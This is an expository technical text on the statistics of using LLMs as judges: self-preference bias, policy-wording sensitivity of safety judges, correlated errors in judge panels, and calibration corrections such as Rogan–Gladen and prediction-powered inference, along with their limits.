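A judge's favouritism towards its own answers is harder to measure than length bias. If GPT-4o gives its own answers the highest scores, it may be biased, or its answers may be the best.

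Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate these explanations. They collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models, which then also served as judges. Three trained annotators rated every answer on six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ × own answer + λ × relative's answer + error

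"Own answer" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "relative's answer" is 1 if another model from the same family wrote it. The self-bias, γ, is the extra score a judge gives its own answer over an equally good one from an unrelated model. In one of the paper's illustrations, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate both answers at 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the unrelated model's answer 0.40.

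The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

These effects look small, but the differences between models were small too. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that a gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would be about the size of the self-bias. Answer length doesn't explain the effect. Judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this association almost disappeared once the regression included the human scores, so the judges' preference for length roughly matched the annotators'.

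A bigger worry is noise in the human ratings. The annotators' average alpha was only 0.28. If that is the reliability of a single annotator, the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.54 for the average of three. Noisy human scores can't fully account for real differences in quality, and part of the remaining difference appears in the regression as self-bias. If a judge's answers were truly 0.04 better than the others and β for error-free human scores were 1, the estimated self-bias would be about 0.46 × 0.04, or 0.018, even for a completely fair judge. Noise could make strong models seem biased towards their own answers and weak models seem biased against theirs.

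Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noise can inflate their estimates of self-bias. But they found a similar pattern when LLM judges from an outside family supplied the reference scores, and noise doesn't easily explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, also favoured itself. Some of the self-bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the judges tested date from 2024 or earlier. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing a judge unrelated to either model.

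### The wording of a safety policy

Safety judges usually read a written policy along with the behaviour they assess. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether rewording the policy changes the verdicts. The judges labelled records of AI agents' actions safe or unsafe. Some rewrites changed the sentence structure, some replaced words with synonyms, and some moved exceptions from individual rules to a section at the start. Three annotators all had to agree that each of these rewrites kept the policy's meaning. The study also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts.

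In the table, the figures for equivalent rewrites are percentage points above the rate at which verdicts changed on identical reruns.

| Judge | Changed on rerun | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites | Extra changes, moved exceptions | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5% |
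| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". Their figures don't support this. The lenient policy changed several times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewrite, and almost all of those changes were from unsafe to safe. But for three of the four smaller judges, equivalent rewrites changed more verdicts than reruns alone would explain.

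The researchers also report that 18–43% of the smaller judges' changed verdicts were "unreasonable", meaning that an equivalent rewrite changed the verdict on a clear case. The figure for GPT-5.6-sol, the largest judge, was 31%, which they take as evidence that even a frontier model is fragile. However, three of the five kinds of rewrite in this analysis were equivalent, and the researchers sampled clear and ambiguous cases equally. If changes occurred at random, about 30% (0.6 × 0.5) would count as unreasonable, so rerun noise alone would produce about the same result as GPT-5.6-sol's.

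Adding irrelevant details to the policy (version numbers and notes about review committees) also changed 2.5–10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. The highest figure was for GPT-5.4-mini, which changed 6.8% of its verdicts on identical reruns, so part of the 10.5% is probably noise.

Weng and colleagues didn't test whether any of this favours particular models. If an evaluator judges two models under the same policy text, a general shift towards "unsafe" affects both. Comparing this year's model with last year's published score is riskier if the policy has changed in between, even if only in layout or version number. The model may then appear to have become less safe when only the judge's instructions have changed.

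### Why high agreement can make false findings more likely

Researchers often report that a judge agrees well with people, then run significance tests on its scores as if people had given them. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scales, this was most likely to produce a false positive when the judge's agreement with people was high. For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk peaked at agreement of about 0.80 to 0.90 on measures such as quadratic-weighted kappa, and returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99.

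A small bias towards one model barely lowers a judge's agreement with people, while random noise lowers it a lot. Noise also makes the bias harder to detect with a significance test. When a judge has little noise, agreement is high and the test can easily detect the bias, which the researcher then mistakes for a difference between the models.

Suppose a judge scores 200 answers from each of two equally good models, and its bias raises one model's scores relative to the other's by a fraction of the standard deviation (SD) of the human scores. The table gives a simplified calculation of the chance of a false positive.

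| Judge's correlation with human scores | Bias of 0.07 SD | Bias of 0.30 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 77% |

Arawjo's simulations used biases labeled mild, moderate and severe, set at 0.03, 0.07 and 0.30 SD, or about 0.03, 0.08 and 0.34 points on the simulated five-point scale. The highest false-positive rates therefore depend on a bias of about a third of a point, which is plausible for some judges but not a measured average. The false-positive risk falls again near perfect agreement because a judge with a severe bias can't reach 0.99 on agreement measures that count a shift in scores as disagreement.

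With yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduces the risk because the judge makes fewer errors that could favour one model. But a kappa of 0.81 still left a false-positive rate of about 37%. If half the labels are yes, that kappa means roughly 9.5% of verdicts are wrong. If every error raised one model's rate or lowered the other's, two equally good models would appear 19 points apart.

Across all of Arawjo's simulated scenarios with numerical scores, tests on raw judge scores gave false positives about 15–17% of the time on average. With real judges' scores, the average was between 57% and 97%, depending on the test. Those figures come from a deliberately harsh setup in which a different LLM judged each group, so the tests mostly detected differences between judges. A careful evaluator wouldn't use different judges within one comparison, but the same problem arises when someone compares a new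 model's score with an old score from a retired judge.

Arawjo concludes that researchers should never trust tests on raw judge scores. That is a sensible default, since agreement figures can't show whether a bias is large enough to matter. But it doesn't mean that most published differences are false. If two versions of the same model write in a similar style, for example, the judge's errors may not favour either one much.

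### A false finding about student essays

Arawjo also gives an example with real scores, from 860 essays by US students learning English. In the paper's scenario, a researcher wants to know whether writing quality differs between four topics. Six LLM judges from six providers score each essay, and the researcher averages their scores. As a check, two people score 30 randomly chosen essays per topic without knowing the topic. The judges' average agrees with the human scores at a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.66, which counts as "substantial agreement" by a common rule of thumb.

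The judges' scores differ significantly across the topics overall (p = 0.00019) and in three of the six pairwise comparisons. For example, essays on distance learning score 0.17 points lower than essays on positive attitudes, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Trained raters had also scored all 860 essays, and their scores show no significant difference (p = 0.47). Compared with these raters, the judges scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and those about distance learning 0.06 points too low. Arawjo redrew the sample of 30 essays per topic 300 times, and the median kappa was 0.63, so the check would usually have reassured the researcher. The false finding would have appeared every time, because it came from the judges' scores for all the essays, which redrawing the sample didn't change.

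The human averages also varied, from 3.06 to 3.15, so a small real difference may exist. Arawjo picked these four topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the case can't show how often judges produce false findings, only that they can do so even with random sampling, blind human raters and six different judges.

### Why nine judges can count as two

Averaging several judges reduces error only to the extent that their errors differ. If each of k judges has error variance σ² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

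σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Independent judges would have a variance of σ² divided by their number, so the panel is worth

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.5, this is 9/5, or 1.8. Adding judges can never raise it above 1/r, which is 2 here.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine judge models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The first five alone were equivalent to 1.96. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were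 right only 90.9% of the time.

The panel also had little or no advantage over its best member. It was right on 72.0% of these items, compared with 71.8% for Qwen3-32B alone, and on two related datasets the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. An evaluator wouldn't know in advance which judge is best, though, so this comparison favours the single judge.

Other panels have shown similar losses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open-weight judges on *RewardBench* pairs and two other preference datasets, and found that they counted as only 2.89 to 3.51 independent judges. The lowest figure was for PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Using different models therefore helps, but they still share many errors.

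Asking the same judge several times helps even less. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.944–0.972 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 judge and 0.664–0.706 for MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.95, five verdicts provide about as much information as 1.04 independent ones. Taking the majority of five verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

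These correlations describe errors on individual items, many of which cancel out when an evaluator compares models over hundreds of prompts. A ranking depends more on whether the judges favour the same model, which none of these studies measured directly. The same formula would apply to that shared bias. If each judge's bias towards a given model had a standard deviation of 3 points and the biases had a correlation of 0.5, averaging nine judges would reduce the standard deviation to 2.2 points, and averaging unlimited judges would reduce it only to 2.1.

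A panel of judges works much better when their biases point in opposite directions. If a GPT judge favours a GPT model by 2 points and a Claude judge favours the competing Claude model by 2 points, the average of their scores favours neither model. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend panels from several model families when no human ratings are available.

Judges from different families can still share a bias, and leniency seems to be one. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a study in which 14 models judged each other's feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught less than 25% of incorrect ones. If the rates were exactly 96% and 25%, J would be only 0.21, and a real 30-point difference between two models would be measured as about 6 points. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*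 reports that majority voting helped only marginally. The researchers instead propose a "minority veto", in which a few objections are enough to reject an output. This makes sense because an objection from a judge that rarely rejects correct work is strong evidence of an error.

### Giving less weight to shared mistakes

Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (2026) proposes keeping the panel but changing how its votes count. An ordinary weighted vote gives more influence to judges that seem more accurate, and treats their errors as independent. The proposed method also learns which judges tend to agree, using an Ising model, a formula that physicists developed for magnets. If each vote v is +1 or −1, the probability of a set of votes, given the correct label, is proportional to

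exp(Σ aᵢvᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ)

Here aᵢ reflects how judge i tends to vote for that label, and wᵢⱼ is positive if judges i and j agree more often than their individual tendencies would predict. The method needs no human labels:

1. Start with rough values for a and w, and use them to estimate the probability of each possible label for every item.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate each judge's tendencies and its links to the others.
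3. Repeat both steps until the estimates settle.

In the simpler version, the links between judges are roughly the same whichever label is correct, and the result is still a weighted vote in which judges that duplicate each other count for less. A second version lets the links depend on the correct label. Balasubramanian's *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives an example in which two judges tend to agree when the correct label is 0 and disagree when it is 1. Their disagreement is then evidence for 1, which a majority vote would miss because the two votes cancel.

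Amazon Science tested the method with ten judges on three yes-or-no tasks. The table shows the accuracy of the best version.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a retrieved text relevant? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a summary good? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

These are large gains for a method that only recombines existing votes. They also qualify Kohli's conclusion that the problem lies in the judges and not in how their votes are combined. Kohli tested methods that estimate each judge's accuracy but not the correlations between judges' errors, and these closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes another method that allows for correlated errors, which Kohli cites as reducing error by up to 25%.

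The Ising model learns only from the judges' votes, so it can discount a group of judges that make the same mistake only if other judges vote differently. If all ten judges prefer the longer answer, their votes look the same as they would if longer answers really were better, so reweighting the votes can't distinguish the two cases.

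## Can a few human labels correct the result?

Human labels can remove a judge's average error even when nobody knows its cause. Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 1,000 prompts, and people label a random 100 of those prompts. These 100 prompts, which have both a human label and a judge verdict, form the calibration set.

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 36 | 4 | 40 |
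| People prefer B | 18 | 42 | 60 |

People preferred A on 40 of the 100 labelled prompts, but the judge picked A on 54 of them. On the other 900 prompts, the judge picked A 60% of the time. Those 900 verdicts alone would make A seem clearly better, with a 95% interval of 57–63%.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the formula for the observed rate, given earlier, for the true rate:

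true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J

If "people prefer A" is the positive case, the judge's sensitivity is 36/40, or 0.9, and its specificity is 42/60, or 0.7. J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is therefore 0.6. Correcting the judge's observed 60% preference for A gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 50%, so the models are tied.

Lee and colleagues recommend this estimator for LLM judges, with an interval that allows for errors in all three inputs. If p is the observed rate on n unlabelled items, θ the corrected rate, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of labelled items on which people prefer A and B, then

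standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J

The standard error is 6.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from 37% to 63%. Most of that width comes from having only 100 human labels. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the margin of error would fall only from 13.5 points to 12.4. Lee and colleagues also add a small-sample adjustment, which makes the interval 36% to 65%.

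The corrected interval is wide but reliable. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with this sensitivity and specificity, using 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals from the raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. On Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and labels on 10% of the pairs, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time. But they were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide to separate models with similar win rates.

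Dividing the calibration labels well can narrow the interval. When the judge is fairly accurate, Lee and colleagues' rule is

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)]

They suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind to get rough error rates, then using the rule to divide the rest. With the judge in the example, the best division would make the interval only about 2% narrower than an even split would if the true rate were near 50%, but about 18% narrower if it were 90%.

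The rule is also hard to follow because evaluators don't know which answer people prefer until they have paid for the label. The rule is more useful when someone can write answers known to be right or wrong.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average and adds the average gap between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the calibration set:

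estimate = judge's average + average of (human label − judge's verdict)

On the labelled prompts, people preferred A 40% of the time and the judge picked A 54% of the time, a gap of −14 points. The judge's average on the other 900 prompts was 60%, so the estimate is 46%. Its standard error comes from two independent samples:

standard error = √(variance of verdicts/900 + variance of gaps/100) ≈ 4.8 points

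This gives an interval of 37–55%, considerably narrower than the Rogan–Gladen interval from the same data.

To see why the estimates differ, one can write the PPI formula another way:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled prompts − judge's average on labelled prompts)

The judge picked A on 60% of the unlabelled prompts and 54% of the labelled ones, so the estimate is 40% plus λ times 6 points. Ordinary PPI sets λ to 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimator is the same formula with λ = 1/J, or 1.67 here. PPI++, a tuned version of PPI, uses the λ that gives the smallest variance.

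| Method | λ | Estimate of A's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts only | – | 60% | 57–63% |
| Human labels only | 0 | 40% | 30–50% |
| Tuned PPI (PPI++) | 0.52 | 43% | 35–51% |
| PPI | 1 | 46% | 37–55% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 50% | 37–63% |

The 6-point difference between labelled and unlabelled prompts arose by chance, because people labelled a random sample. Part of it probably reflects a real difference between the two sets of prompts, and part comes from the judge's random errors. Rogan–Gladen treats all of it as a real difference that judge error has shrunk, so it scales the difference up. Tuned PPI scales it down to allow for the random errors.

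### Which correction should an evaluator use?

With a random calibration set, tuned PPI is the best correction to use. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, tuned PPI has the smallest variance possible for a well-behaved estimator. Ordinary PPI comes next, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise of the three. In the paper's simulations, tuned PPI's intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than ordinary PPI's. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as tuned PPI's.

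Rogan–Gladen can give a worse estimate than the same human labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when it gives a better one, assuming unlimited judge verdicts and equal sensitivity and specificity. If the true rate is 50%, sensitivity and specificity must both be above 85.4%. If both are 90%, Rogan–Gladen helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%, which excludes most safety evaluations of rare behaviour. Tuned PPI avoids this problem with large samples, because it can set λ close to zero when the judge is uninformative.

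Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They used 10% of the votes as the calibration set. The judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46. For some combinations of judge and models, the interval from raw verdicts never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data. The average widths of the 90% intervals from the three corrections were:

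| Method | Average width |
|---|---|
| Tuned PPI | 27–30 points |
| PPI | 35–44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points |

Tuned PPI clearly performs best, but the comparison omits an estimate from the human labels alone. With 41 to 49 votes, a standard 90% interval for that estimate would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing in this test, even with the best correction.

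One advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the calibration set can have a different mix of cases from the new prompts. Suppose an evaluator reuses an old set on which people preferred A 75% of the time, but A's true win rate on the new prompts is 50%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 and 0.7 on both sets, it also picks A on 75% of the old prompts, so its average gap from the human labels is zero. PPI then makes no correction and reports 60%, while Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 50%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations. Rogan–Gladen's advantage depends on the judge's error rates staying the same, which is doubtful if the new answers are also longer or harder to judge. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers.

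### When two models share one calibration set

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs only the judge's error rates, but Fiedler shows that measuring them once and reusing them for every model can give badly wrong results. When two models share a calibration set, the correction only divides the reported difference between them by J, which also magnifies any bias in that difference.

Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. The judge's specificity is 0.7 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.9 for model A and 0.8 for model B, perhaps because B explains its answers less clearly. The judge scores A at 72% and B at 65%. Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens this false lead from 7 points to nearly 12.

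A low J also magnifies random error. The variance due to judge verdicts grows with 1/J², as in the earlier sample-size formula. For a given reported difference, the variance due to the calibration set grows with 1/J⁴, so halving J multiplies it by 16.

Fiedler tested the corrections on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judges saw a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct one. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of that lead were:

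| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration set | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate sets | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, separate sets, same number of labels as the shared set | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and it accepted most wrong answers from both. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The shared correction used Qwen's error rates for both models, so it made a wrong result much worse and still reported high confidence. Tuned PPI put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead. Because the judge was so poor on Gemma's answers, tuned PPI estimated Gemma's score almost entirely from the labelled questions, and Gemma apparently did better on those than on the rest.

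The mathematics questions are more worrying because the warning signs were weaker. The models scored almost the same, and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them. Yet the shared correction put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, while tuned PPI put it less than one point behind with both. Finding no significant difference in J is therefore weak evidence that models can safely share a correction, especially when their scores are close.

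Checking whether two models can share a calibration set requires human labels for both, which cancels much of the reduction in labelling. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, the difference between the two values, and intervals for all three. This matters most on leaderboards that grade each model separately or compare it with a baseline. When the judge compares models A and B directly, human labels on a random sample of those pairs already capture any bias toward either model.

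### How many labels does a judge save?

A useful way to express the gain is the effective number of labels, meaning how many human labels alone would give an equally precise estimate. For tuned PPI it is

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where n is the number of human labels, N the total number of items, and ρ the correlation between human labels and judge verdicts. If people and the judge each pick A half the time, ρ is twice their agreement rate minus 1. The table shows what 100 human labels are worth.

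| Judge–human agreement | ρ | Effective labels, 1,000 items | Effective labels, unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.32 | 110 | 111 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 129 | 133 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 179 | 196 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 369 | 526 |

If a judge agrees with human labels 85% of the time, adding 900 of its verdicts to 100 human labels reduces the margin of error from 9.8 points to 7.3, as much as 79 more human labels would. At 66% agreement, the 900 verdicts help only as much as 10 more labels. The best judge in Yang and colleagues' test matched 74.2% of Chatbot Arena votes. At that rate, 100 labels plus the 900 verdicts would be as precise as about 130 labels alone.

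Arawjo's rule of thumb, derived from simulations, is that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. On balanced choices, these values correspond to agreement of about 82% and 72%. Tuning λ is unreliable with few labels, so Arawjo's software, evalstats, stabilizes the estimate of λ and reports nothing with fewer than 15 human labels. Even 15 human labels alone, without a judge, would give a margin of error of about 25 points on a win rate near 50%.

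Human disagreement also limits how many human votes a judge can save when estimating vote share. If the overall vote is close to even, no judge's ρ² with single human votes can exceed 2a − 1, where a is the human–human agreement rate, because even the best judge can only predict how the votes on each pair split. When people agree 63% of the time, as in Anthropic's 2022 project, an estimate from 100 human votes and a judge can be no more precise than one from about 135 human votes alone. At 81% agreement, the limit is about 263 votes.

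When one outcome is rare, a judge with high agreement may not reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model's answers are safe 95% of the time, and a judge flags 5% of answers as unsafe at random. The judge will agree with people on 90.5% of answers and report the correct overall rate, but ρ is zero. An evaluator who doesn't already know that the rate is correct would need as many human labels as without the judge.

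### Why the saving is often less than half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this limitation is especially severe when the model under test is better than the judge. If the judge's verdicts are correct on at least half of the items, but on no more items than the model truly succeeds on, then ρ² is at most one half. An unbiased correction can then at most double the effective number of human labels, however many verdicts the judge gives.

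The proof has two parts. The first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimator can be. Dorner and colleagues calculate this limit for yes-or-no scores and find that tuned PPI reaches it, so no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²).

The second part finds the largest ρ² that the condition on the judge allows. An example shows why it can't exceed one half:

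1. A model succeeds on 90% of items, and the judge is right on 90% of them.
2. In the best case, the judge flags every failure, so all its mistakes are false alarms. It flags 20% of the items, half of them wrongly.
3. The unflagged items are all successes, so there is nothing left to learn about them. But a flagged item is as likely to be a success as a failure, and only a human label can tell which.
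4. Without the judge, the variance per item is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. With it, the remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05. The labels are worth 0.09/0.05, or 1.8 times as much.

In this best case the multiplier is 2b, so it approaches 2 as the model approaches perfection. In a worse case, the judge grades answers by comparing them with its own, and the model is right whenever the judge is. The judge then marks the model wrong on every question that only the model gets right, and the multiplier can't exceed 1.125.

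Dorner and colleagues also measured the best possible multiplier on real data. When GPT-4 judged MT-Bench answers, the multiplier came close to two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, it exceeded two only when the strongest models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. For most other pairs of judge and evaluated model, it was well below two. They note that earlier studies of PPI for evaluating models rarely found gains above 50%.

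The theorem has several important exceptions:

- **Win rates near 50%.** A model that wins half its comparisons has a b of 50%, and any useful judge is right more often than that. Only the general limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) then applies. On balanced choices, more than doubling the labels requires agreement above 85.4%.
- **Tasks that are easier to judge than to do.** If the judge makes only half as many errors as the model, the limit rises from two to four.
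- **Judges that report probabilities.** Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit of two for PPI with such judges. In their tests, probabilities were always more useful than plain verdicts.
- **Better sampling.** Dividing the items into groups and correcting each group separately can help if the judge is much better on some groups. When Claude judged GPT-4 on the 57 MMLU subjects, the multiplier exceeded two on only six of them.
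- **Biased estimators and shared information.** The theorem covers unbiased methods that measure the judge's errors afresh for each model. Reusing labels across models can save more, but it risks the errors that Fiedler found.

When the theorem applies, an evaluation that would need 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, so the judge can't replace most of the human work. Halving the number of labels is still valuable if expert labels are expensive.

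### Safety thresholds and bounded error rates

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below an agreed limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert that limit into the rate at which the judge should flag answers, then lower that rate to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. This keeps the chance of approving an unsafe model at a chosen level, such as 5%.

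Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of acceptable answers. The judge would then flag 30% of answers from a model exactly at the limit. If these error rates were known, a model would pass if the judge flagged fewer than 29.2% of 10,000 answers. If they are instead estimated from 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, the cut-off falls to about 25%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 18.8%. Using the 100 labels alone, a model would pass with a measured failure rate below 17.9%. The 10,000 verdicts help only slightly because the 100 labels give only a rough estimate of the judge's error rates. The researchers acknowledge that PPI is usually better at recognizing safe models, but prefer their own test because it shows what kind of errors the judge makes.

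Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, instead accept a little bias to reduce variance. They estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a plausible range, by default a 75% interval based on the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. Both figures are best cases, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarce. A 75% interval will also miss the true error rate about a quarter of the time.

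### Can the judge replace an annotator?

Some researchers use human labels to decide whether to trust a judge at all. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror propose a test for this, which needs at least three people who have labelled the same items:

1. Set one person aside, and compare both that person's labels and the judge's with those of the remaining people.
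2. Count the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge does.
3. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a small allowance, which reflects the judge's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every person. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

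This test is fairer than comparing judge–human agreement with human–human agreement, because the judge and the person are scored on the same items against the same reference labels. But a judge can still pass by siding with the majority, which a person with unusual tastes cannot do. More importantly, the test pools all the items, so a judge that favours one model by 3 points could easily pass even though its win rates would still need correcting.

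The test also needs a different labelling plan from the corrections. Dorner and Hardt showed that the best way to estimate a win rate is usually to collect one label on each of many items, but comparing a judge with individual people requires several people to label the same items. If three people each label 100 randomly chosen items out of 1,000, any two will share only about 10 items, and all three will share about one. An agreement rate of 80% on 10 items has a margin of error of roughly 25 points, which makes it nearly impossible to tell whether the judge or the people are more consistent.

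An evaluator who needs both results should therefore plan the overlap. With 300 labels, three people could all label the same 50 randomly chosen items and then 50 different items each. All 200 items could then be used for the correction, and the 50 shared items for comparing people with the judge.

### What no correction removes

Every correction treats the human labels as the target, so it reproduces their errors. If careless annotators reverse 10% of their labels at random, a true majority share of 70% becomes 66%, and PPI will estimate 66%. If both the annotators and the judge favour confident but wrong answers, that preference remains in the result, even though the two agree closely on the calibration set.

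The kind of label also determines what the correction estimates. In the earlier example with a 65–35 split on every prompt, model A had a majority share of 70% but a vote share of 56%. A correction based on single votes would estimate the vote share. Majority votes from panels of five would give about 61%, since a small panel often picks the less popular answer. Evaluators would need much larger panels or a model of how people disagree to recover the majority share.

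The choice of items to label can do as much damage. Evaluators often send people the cases where the judge was unsure because this seems an efficient use of their time. Suppose the judge overrates model A by 20 points on the hardest fifth of prompts and by 2 points on the rest, or 5.6 points overall. If people label only the hard prompts, PPI will subtract 20 points instead of 5.6. Evaluators can still label more of the hard cases if they record each item's chance of selection and give more weight to items they were less likely to select. Chen and colleagues describe an estimator that does this.

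But weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of being selected. In safety evaluations, people often check only the answers that the judge flagged. This shows how many flags are false alarms, but not how many harmful answers the judge missed. If one in every thousand unflagged answers is harmful, even a random sample of 500 would probably contain none, so a judge's sensitivity to rare behaviour is hard to measure.

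Finally, a correction may no longer be valid when the judge or the models change. Replacing the judge is easier to handle, because evaluators can run the new judge on the old labelled answers without collecting new human labels. A new model gives new answers, and the judge's errors on them may differ, so evaluators need new human labels for that model to use PPI. For example, if developers correct for a judge's bias toward long answers and their next model writes shorter ones, the old correction may lower that model's score for a bias that no longer helps it.

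## Does reward-model accuracy predict training results?

Noise can affect the labels a reward model learns from, the labels developers test it on, and the language model they train with it. The damage differs at each stage, so a reward model's benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to how good the language model will be.

### Noisy training labels and noisy test labels

Suppose a share p of careful labels would favour answer A, and mistakes reverse each label with probability f. The labels then behave like verdicts from a judge with a J of 1 − 2f, so for the share of labels that actually favour A,

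observed share − 1/2 = (1 − 2f) × (p − 1/2)

As long as f, the share of labels reversed by mistake, is below one half, the noise shrinks every margin but leaves the same answer ahead. If f is 20%, a 90% preference becomes 74% and a 60% preference becomes 56%. The corresponding Bradley–Terry score gaps fall from 2.20 to 1.05 and from 0.41 to 0.24.

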